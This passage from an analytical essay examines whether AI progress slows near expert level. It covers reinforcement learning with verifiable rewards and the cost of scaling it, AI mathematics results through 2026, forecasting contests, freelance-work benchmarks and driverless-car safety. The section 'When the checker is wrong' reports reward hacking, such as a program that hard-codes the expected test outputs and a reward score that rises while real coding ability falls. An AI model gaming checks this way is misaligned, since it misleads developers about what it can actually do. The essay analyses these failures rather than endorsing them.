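ProRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, gives some evidence, however, that this training can add new abilities. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares it with its base model on graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points match. On problems labelled as having 15 points, ProRL always succeeded on the first attempt. The base model did so only 10 percent of the time but solved every problem within 512 attempts, so ProRL may just be more reliable. On the 20-point problems, the base model solved none in two attempts, while ProRL solved 88.1 percent in one attempt and 98.0 percent in two. That looks more like a new ability, though two attempts are too few to show that the base model could never succeed.

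*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) offers an explanation for the falling pass@256 scores. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems.

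Some problems that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries would still fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time.

In their other experiment, which is more persuasive, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. Under group-relative scoring, these problems would have had no effect on training. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong attempt a negative reward, which made the model less likely to repeat it and more likely to try something else. A method they built on this result raised pass@256 on the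 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, while a standard method lowered it to 46.7 percent. The new method's gain is only three problems, and on three larger tests its pass@256 was within half a point of the original model's.

Making more attempts at each problem during training may also help. *BroRL* (2025) reports that in a simulation, training no longer made correct answers less likely once the number of attempts was large enough. But when Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, pass@k improved only slightly, and the original model still overtook the trained one.

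Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a model with about a billion weights on school mathematics. Training raised its pass@1 from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That conclusion is reasonable for the 94.5 percent of problems it could solve beforehand, but the rise in pass@256 is, if anything, evidence for some new ability. They also found that internal signs of the model detecting errors in reasoning were about equally clear throughout training.

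The difference between reliability and ability matters less on long problems. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.0006 percent of the time, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it solves the long one 35 percent of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now do something that was practically impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that verifiable rewards create new abilities in this way, by making a model more reliable at small tasks it can already do and joining them into longer chains of reasoning.

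Ordinary training with verifiable rewards therefore seems mostly to make models more reliable, while adding some new ability on problems just beyond their reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers treat finding new solutions and making familiar ones reliable as separate goals, because a single reward for correct answers does not distinguish between them. However, most of the evidence comes from small models and short training runs, and AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

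### When the checker is wrong

Training rewards whatever passes the check. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests use three particular lists. A program that stores the three expected results will pass without being able to sort anything. Group-relative scoring gives this attempt the same credit as a program that really sorts, so training makes the trick more common and raises the reward without improving the model's ability to write sorting programs.

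This problem is worst on the hardest tasks. Suppose a checker accepts one in every thousand wrong answers. If a model solves a problem half the time, 99.9 percent of the accepted answers are right, but if it solves the problem only 0.001 percent of the time, about 1 percent are. Any discoveries would have to come from problems at the edge of the model's ability, where almost all the answers that training rewards could be wrong.

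A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues used a common-sense test with five options per question, so guessing works 20 percent of the time. They tried to collect more correct answers by making the model's attempts more random, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. Models trained on those attempts did worse, and in arithmetic their written steps eventually became meaningless.

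When DeepSeek used another AI model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score R1's helpfulness, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek noticed the false gains because it also tested R1 on these problems, which the reward didn't measure. It therefore used fixed rules to score reasoning problems, and limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

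A real gain in scores can be misleading if the checker is strict about format. The checkers in many of these experiments look for the final answer inside a box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the untrained model's scores rose on every test. They conclude that part of the improvement from short training runs comes from learning the expected answer format.

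### How much does this training cost?

An attempt marked only right or wrong gives a model at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 2 percent, the average falls to 0.14 bits per attempt, and at 0.001 percent to about 0.0002. Each of R1-Zero's attempts could run to 65,536 tokens, whereas in ordinary training on text a model learns something from every token.

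*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of ordinary training on text. But each bit can be more useful, because a reward shows whether a whole solution worked, while much of what a model learns from ordinary text concerns wording. R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME for a small fraction of V3's training cost suggests that those few bits can be very useful.

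Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of raising a model's score: more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. A gain that takes 100 times as much computing power per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

*How well does RL scale?*, an online version of the essay, extends this to the jumps between OpenAI's early models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much training computation as the last. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times as much computing power per answer. Matching it with reinforcement learning would take roughly the square of that increase, or about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation. Ord calls this an educated guess.

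Epoch AI replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, each doubling of computation would still help as much as it does in ordinary training. For its returns to shrink faster, that multiple would have to grow. It may well grow, because models are taking on longer tasks, and a month-long project could still receive only a single mark.

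Reinforcement learning is also less practical when answers take a long time to check. DeepSeek did little of it on software engineering for this reason. R1 solved 49.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 42.0 percent for V3. On the AIME math competition, R1 scored about twice as high as V3.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how returns change during long training runs, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Their results fit S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off. A curve of this kind has the form

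score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*m*/*C*)^*b*)

where *C* is the computing power used, *m* is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60, *m* is 10,000 GPU hours and *b* is 1. It reaches 40 percent after 10,000 hours. The next three doublings add 6.7, 5.3 and 3.6 points, and no amount of further training would take it past 60.

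### Is this the predicted slowdown?

These costs support the premise that discovery is slower than copying, but they don't show that the slowdown is linked to human level. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a substantially higher ceiling, and they treat the ceiling as something that training design can also change. If models were levelling off because they had no better human examples to copy, we would expect models of all sizes to level off near the same human standard.

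The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument either. R1-Zero switched from copying human examples to trial and error while it was still far below the best human mathematicians, and its scores then rose quickly.

Ord attributes such rapid gains to how little developers had been spending on reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends $99 million on ordinary training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from $100 million to $109 million. A second tenfold increase raises it to $199 million, and a third to almost $1.1 billion. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, progress will slow sharply once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget.

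That could happen at any level of skill, so it might happen near human level by coincidence. We could tell the two causes apart by looking at subjects where models are still far below experts. If the gains from reinforcement learning are getting smaller there too, cost is the likelier explanation.

The need for answer keys could slow AI progress specifically near human level. DeepSeek didn't need human-written reasoning examples to train R1-Zero, but it did need mathematics problems with known answers to mark the model's work. The hardest problems with known answers are usually ones that top experts have already solved, so the supply runs out near the top of the human range. Beyond that point, developers need a checker that can recognise a correct solution nobody has found before and is accurate enough that rare discoveries don't get lost among false successes. Formal proof checkers come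 closest to meeting both conditions, so if a lack of answer keys is what slows AI down, progress should slow less in mathematics than in most other fields.

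## Did progress slow when AI reached expert level in mathematics?

In October 2021, AI systems still struggled with primary school word problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics. If AI slows down near human level, the later part of this progress should have taken longer than the earlier part.

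### From school problems to the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, sets six problems over two days, each worth 7 points. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested its AlphaProof system on that year's problems. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search like AlphaZero's. The model proposes steps in Lean, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model trains on the proofs that succeed. DeepMind trained it on about a million problems that another model had translated into Lean.

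Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. It had two advantages over the students. Experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours in total.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary English within the students' time limit. Both failed the sixth problem, which a few students solved, so the models matched top contestants but did not beat the best.

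### From the Olympiad to open problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. The mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions that people had already published. The first real successes were on minor problems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved one of Erdős's problems largely on their own.

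AI soon solved famous problems too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first to 20 May, when OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids and one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours, according to *פריצת דרך או משחק מלוכלך?* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Walla.

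On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. Of those 372, the model fully solved 63 percent (about 6 percent of all the problems it tried) and solved special cases of another 27 percent.

| Date | Level reached | Months before or after Olympiad gold |
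|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Struggles with primary-school word problems | 45 before |
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver | 12 before |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | 0 |
| January 2026 | A minor open problem | 6 after |
| May 2026 | A fairly famous open problem | 10 after |
| September 2026 | A Millennium Problem | 14 after |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | 16 after |

By these dates, going from school problems to Olympiad gold took almost three times as long as going from gold to the Riemann hypothesis. Other reasonable dates reverse the order. GPT-4 could solve more than 90 percent of primary-school word problems in March 2023. If we start there and count AlphaProof's near miss of gold in 2024 as matching top contestants, the first stage took 16 months and the second took 28.

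Even 28 months is a short time to go from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. A strong student can solve an Olympiad problem in an hour or two, while mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and still projected 2035 just before the announcement.

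Olympiad gold is below the top of the human range, though. Professional mathematicians know far more than any contestant, so AI still had plenty to copy after July 2025. It probably didn't surpass the best people on any famous problem until May 2026, so there is only about half a year of progress to check for a slowdown.

### What was new about the Hirsch result

On 24 November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns *polytopes*, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, such as cubes. We can walk along a cube's edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that the number of steps needed never exceeds the number of flat sides minus the dimension, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that broke this limit by about 5 percent.

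Mathematicians then asked whether a looser limit might hold. The polynomial version of the conjecture allows any polynomial limit, such as the cube of the number of sides. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts recalls that some specialists expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, but most wouldn't have bet either way.

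OpenAI's model showed that no such limit holds by describing a family of polytopes in which the longest walk eventually exceeds every polynomial formula. This remains true even if each step can cross a larger face instead of a single edge, as long as the dimension of those faces grows slowly enough.

The question matters because of *linear programming*, finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. The possible plans form a shape of this kind, with a best plan at one of its corners. The widely used simplex method finds it by moving from corner to corner. The disproof means no rule for choosing the next corner can keep the path reasonably short in every case. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real software uses tricks that this description omits, and the smallest shape in the proof reportedly has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

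OpenAI published a better method for linear programming on the same day. Earlier methods that are guaranteed to be efficient may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in a problem have more digits. The new algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, which means that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

Along with the Hirsch question, OpenAI's papers of 24 November resolved a problem about families of sets that a large group of people had failed to solve. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Kalai recounts running open online collaborations on the Hirsch question in 2010 and on the sets problem in 2015 and 2016, neither of which found a solution.

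### What was new about the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. If each whole number *x* above 2 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to one million. There are actually 78,498, about 130 fewer. In its simplest version, the hypothesis is that this difference is never much larger than the square root of the number we count up to (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). For one million, the square root is 1,000.

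In one of its October results, OpenAI had proved a weaker limit, with the power 7/8 in place of the square root. For primes up to 10^24, that limit allows a difference of roughly 10^21. The full hypothesis allows only about 10^12, a billion times smaller.

Alpöge's proof derives from a method that Stepanov used on a related problem in number systems with finitely many elements. The method uses a polynomial to limit the number of solutions. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, even counting repeated zeros, such as the zero of (*x* − 3)² at 3, which counts twice. If the polynomial has a zero that counts ten times at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

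Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the new proof imitates a repeated zero with a long chain of *theta lifts*. Theta lifts are an existing technique for carrying information between families of highly symmetric functions.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and a draft in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof was correct. Volunteers had run it through several independently written checkers and compared its final statement with the standard statement of the hypothesis. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument.

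### How much did people contribute?

People contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, and credits it with suggesting how long the chain of theta lifts should be. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without months of expert guidance.

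An earlier attempt gives this argument some support. Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude failed but produced a different result about the same function.

OpenAI says most of the October results needed much less help and came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the prompt, the computing time or the amount of human steering for the Hirsch disproof, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

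Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Months before Alpöge's announcement, he had shared a draft of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians. He says the draft still has problems. If he can repair it, the proof Alpöge announced will be weaker evidence that AI has passed the best mathematicians.

### Formalising a known proof

*Formalising* a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents, supervised by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its agents wrote the formal version in 24 days.

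These formalisation projects are closer to copying than to discovery, because people had already found the ideas and written them down. They still involve some original work, since published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious, and the Axiom project exposed errors that someone had to repair. But a published proof gives the system statements to aim for, whereas a system working on an open problem may spend all its effort on an approach that can't work. The dates of these projects therefore don't belong in the comparison between winning contest gold and solving open problems.

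### Why solved problems make a poor scale

Open problems have no equivalent of Elo ratings to measure their difficulty. Fame is a rough guide, since it partly reflects how long people have failed to solve a problem, but a problem that is hard for people may be easy for AI. For example, a conjecture may have a counterexample that takes only a long search to find. But counterexamples made up 21 percent of the October results, so most of the results were not of this kind.

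A simple count of mathematical results can give equal weight to very different advances. Two results on the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, each broke a barrier from the 1960s or settled where the barrier lies, but one saves far more work than the other. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the running time of OpenAI's October method as *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a million measurements, that would save less than a trillionth of the work. In November, OpenAI proved that about *n* √(log *n*) steps are enough in the usual theoretical model, and that no method can do better. If we ignore constant factors, that cuts the work for a million measurements to less than a quarter.

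Publication dates add to the problem. OpenAI released its October papers on one day, though some are dated two weeks earlier. A new system may also solve a large backlog of problems already within its reach, and then find few others it can solve. The count would rise very quickly and then fall, even if the system's ability had improved steadily.

The sequence is still strong evidence that progress didn't halt at human level. It shows no sign of a sharp slowdown, though it can't rule out a moderate one.

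### Why did it happen so fast?

Automatic checking is part of the explanation. It gives models a training signal and lets researchers trust proofs too long for a person to read. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several results without one had failed. But only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model evidently doesn't need a formal check to produce a good argument. Marcus (2026) points out in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the model, and that the system might rely on Lean and artificial training data in ways that wouldn't work in other fields.

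Large computing budgets seem less important for most of the results. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which it published a result. That is less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. The hardest problems probably cost much more. OpenAI says the 7/8 result, for instance, did not come from its standard procedure.

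A third explanation is that mathematicians had left many useful combinations of their methods untried. A person who knows 100 techniques can combine them in 4,950 pairs, while a model that has learned 10,000 can combine them in almost 50 million. The 7/8 paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and the Riemann proof draws on techniques from across number theory. If most of the new theorems come from such combinations, catch-up progress can itself produce discoveries, because a system that has copied enough methods can prove things that none of their inventors could.

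Some results fit this explanation less well. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". Terence Tao said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Until people understand the proofs, we can't tell how much they contain of new types of mathematics and how much of new connections.

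If progress comes mainly from untried combinations of known methods, it could still slow at a level well above any one mathematician's, once AI has used up the best combinations. But new theorems also add methods to combine. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later.

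## What has happened near expert level where answers are hard to check?

A computer can check a formal proof as soon as somebody writes it, but nobody can check a forecast until the event happens. A logo or an architect's drawing has no single right answer, so a person has to judge it. In driving, the most important outcome is injury, which is so rare that it takes millions of miles to measure how often a car causes one. If easy checking took AI past the best mathematicians, progress near human level should be slower in forecasting, design and driving.

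### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI programs, or bots. It chooses the professionals for their record on the site and the bots for their scores on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April. According to Metaculus, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts to keep the bots from copying them.

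On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and *p* is the probability that the professionals gave to it, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60 percent chance, bots that gave it 49 percent would score −20, and bots that gave it 59.4 percent would score −1.

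| Season | Bots' average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The April to June 2025 result comes from 93 questions and the spring 2026 result from 99. The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which gives a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. The interval in the last row is estimated from that p-value.

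Individual bots did worse than the team. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking of individual bots and professionals, and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. These rankings slightly overstate how well the professionals would do alone, because each of them could learn from the other nine.

Combining bots helped only when the bots were good. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, because averaging couldn't make up for including so many weak forecasters.

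### Has forecasting reached a plateau?

The bots gained about 19 points between the spring rounds of 2025 and 2026, then only one more by summer. That looks like a sharp slowdown at the level of the best people.

The two latest rounds are too noisy to establish a slowdown. Wilson's figures imply that the true change between them could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 8. At their earlier pace of roughly 2 points a month, the bots would have gained about 8 points in the four months between the rounds, which is at the edge of that range. The scores had also shown no improvement over the first four rounds, and then most of the gap disappeared.

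Another possibility is that the professionals are already close to the best forecasts anyone could make. *Stižu superprognostičari*, an Economist article that Jutarnji list (2026) published in Croatian, raises the question of whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, given everything anyone could know beforehand, and the professionals say 60 percent. A bot that says 40 percent will score −16 on average against them, while a perfect bot, which says 70 percent, will average only about +2. Most of the gain in score therefore comes before a bot matches the professionals, so a bot that improved steadily from poor to perfect would seem to stop improving just after catching up with them.

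This would happen to any forecaster, whether or not it learned by copying people, so counting it as a catch-up slowdown would be a mistake.

But the two teams don't seem to have reached such a limit yet. Two teams at the limit would give nearly the same probabilities, so the score on every question would be close to zero. In spring 2026 the scores on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points, judging by the width of the interval. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. At least one team must have left useful information unused. We could test this further by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If the average beat both teams, there would still be room to improve.

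### Other contests between people and AI

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. AI systems took the first two places in the contest that ended in September 2026. No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The win is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because somebody has to come first and the winner of a large field is usually lucky as well as good. The previous Cup had about fifty questions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). People finished first and second, with an AI third. How well the bots do overall is probably more informative than who wins. In August, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five bots in the top ten. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language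 models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. One reason was that the models seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Their success with open mathematical problems removed that reason.

A third comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably matched them on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Parity here means that we can't tell the two apart from the results.

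Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that employs superforecasters, objects that the AI systems were anchored to market prices and so moved whenever the market moved. If that is right, it matters for the copying argument, because a bot that mostly repeats the market's price will quickly match the market's accuracy and then stay there, with nothing else to copy. Metaculus's team comparison is less open to this objection, though a bot that searches the web may still find betting odds on a similar question. Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in spring 2025 but not in either round of 2026.

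AI forecasters look weaker on questions that are harder to score. Some of these are conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won the next election. If the party loses, nobody finds out whether the forecast was good. Researchers told Alexander (2026), for *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, although it equals or beats them at ordinary ones. To measure the difference, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

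AI systems can also share people's blind spots. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI solved one in September. One miss is weak evidence, but Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do projects that clients have paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, an average of more than 25 hours each. The median project was smaller, at about 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety.

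An AI agent receives the project and has to deliver finished work, which people then compare with what the paid professional delivered. The main result, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of 240 projects, or about 6. Import AI (2026) reported that the figure had reached 16.1 percent (about 39 projects) by July 2026, and in November Anthropic announced 41.3 percent (about 99) for Claude Fable 5.2. The November figure depends on a single model, since Anthropic's table gave about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

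The rate rose by about 1.6 percentage points a month up to July and by about 6 points a month after that. In log-odds, it rose by roughly 0.24 a month and then 0.31. Because there were only six successes at the start, we can't be sure that progress sped up, but we see no sign that it slowed.

A modest gain in reliability on each part of a project can produce a rise this steep without a sudden jump in ability, as with long mathematics problems. If a project has ten parts and all of them must be good, raising accuracy per part from 69 to 92 percent lifts the success rate from 2.5 to more than 40 percent. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found this sort of gradual improvement in shorter tasks. They collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs, and found that AI was getting better at most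 of the tasks at once, with little evidence of abrupt jumps confined to a few.

So a field can progress very fast without automatic checks. This is consistent with the copying argument, which predicts fast progress while agents still fail most of the projects, as they do now, and a slowdown later. The automation rate has two weaknesses as a way to detect that slowdown.

First, nobody knows what score counts as human level. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, judges might prefer or accept the second version only 60 or 70 percent of the time, depending on how often they call a tie. A score of 41.3 percent could then be closer to the typical freelancer's level than it looks, and scores could level off well short of 100.

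The second is that the test gives no extra credit for being better than the professional. An animation slightly better than the freelancer's and one far better than anything a person has made both count as one success, so the success rate would level off even if the agents kept improving. The best people in each field may also be much better than the freelancers in the test, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI had reached their level.

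A high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole jobs, either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employed designer also has to find out what the client really wants, and may learn only months later whether a design worked.

### Driving

Driving has the largest record of any of these fields. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

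That puts the cars well above the average driver, but the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It's much harder to say whether the cars are better than the best drivers. Suppose average drivers have three injury crashes per million miles. One who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and can expect 1.8 injury crashes. About one in six such drivers would have none, purely by luck, so a spotless record doesn't identify the best drivers. It may be impossible to measure how safe the best drivers are this way.

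The same rarity makes it hard to see whether the cars are still improving. If Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the baseline of three per million miles, they would have about 54 in 100 million miles. Chance would typically move that number by about 7, or 14 percent, so if the cars became 10 percent safer the next year, we probably couldn't tell from the crash count. As the cars get safer, there are also fewer crashes to count or learn from. A single total for all the miles up to June 2026 can't show whether progress has slowed.

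Waymo's cars also still make mistakes that few human drivers would. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

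An injury rate doesn't include a mistake like this if nobody gets hurt. The cars seem to be far better than people at most of the driving they do, but worse in some rare situations that a person would understand at a glance. KataGo had a similar weakness with rings of stones. So there may be no single date on which AI passes human level at driving as a whole, and therefore no single point at which to look for a slowdown.

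### How strong is the contrast with checkable work?

ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that software can score automatically. In the same month, the model completed 41.3 percent of the freelance projects. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the two tests have different standards. An easier set of freelance projects would have narrowed the gap without any change in the model.

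Comparing AI with the best people in each field is more useful. By the end of 2026, AI had proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and it had roughly matched teams of professionals at forecasting. It still did worse than ordinary freelancers on most projects. It drove more safely than the average person but failed in some unusual situations. AI is clearly furthest ahead in mathematics, which fits Ord's view that models improve most where they can try repeatedly and have their answers checked.

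Mathematics had pulled ahead only recently. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven out of ten research-level problems basically right in a test set by leading mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Language models were judged at the time to be useful but deeply flawed assistants. The contrast with forecasting and freelance work was smaller that month, and those fields may also look different a few months from now.

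The contrast in the speed of progress is much weaker. Scores on freelance work were rising fast in November, and Waymo's total does not reveal a trend. Only forecasting shows anything like a slowdown near expert level, and that evidence comes from two rounds, the second with an interval about 12 points wide.

Part of the apparent advantage of mathematics also comes from how people measure progress. Once an AI's proof of an unsolved problem passes Lean, everyone can see that it has done something no person had managed. A superhuman animation would count as a tie with a freelancer's work, and a superhuman forecaster might need to answer hundreds of questions to show that it was better than people. With a standard deviation of 18 points per question, as in spring 2026, it would take about 320 questions to distinguish an average lead of 2 points clearly from chance. Metaculus asks its professionals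 about a hundred questions a season, so even a perfect forecaster with that lead might need a year to show it.

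## Would learning from experience remove the slowdown outside games and proofs?

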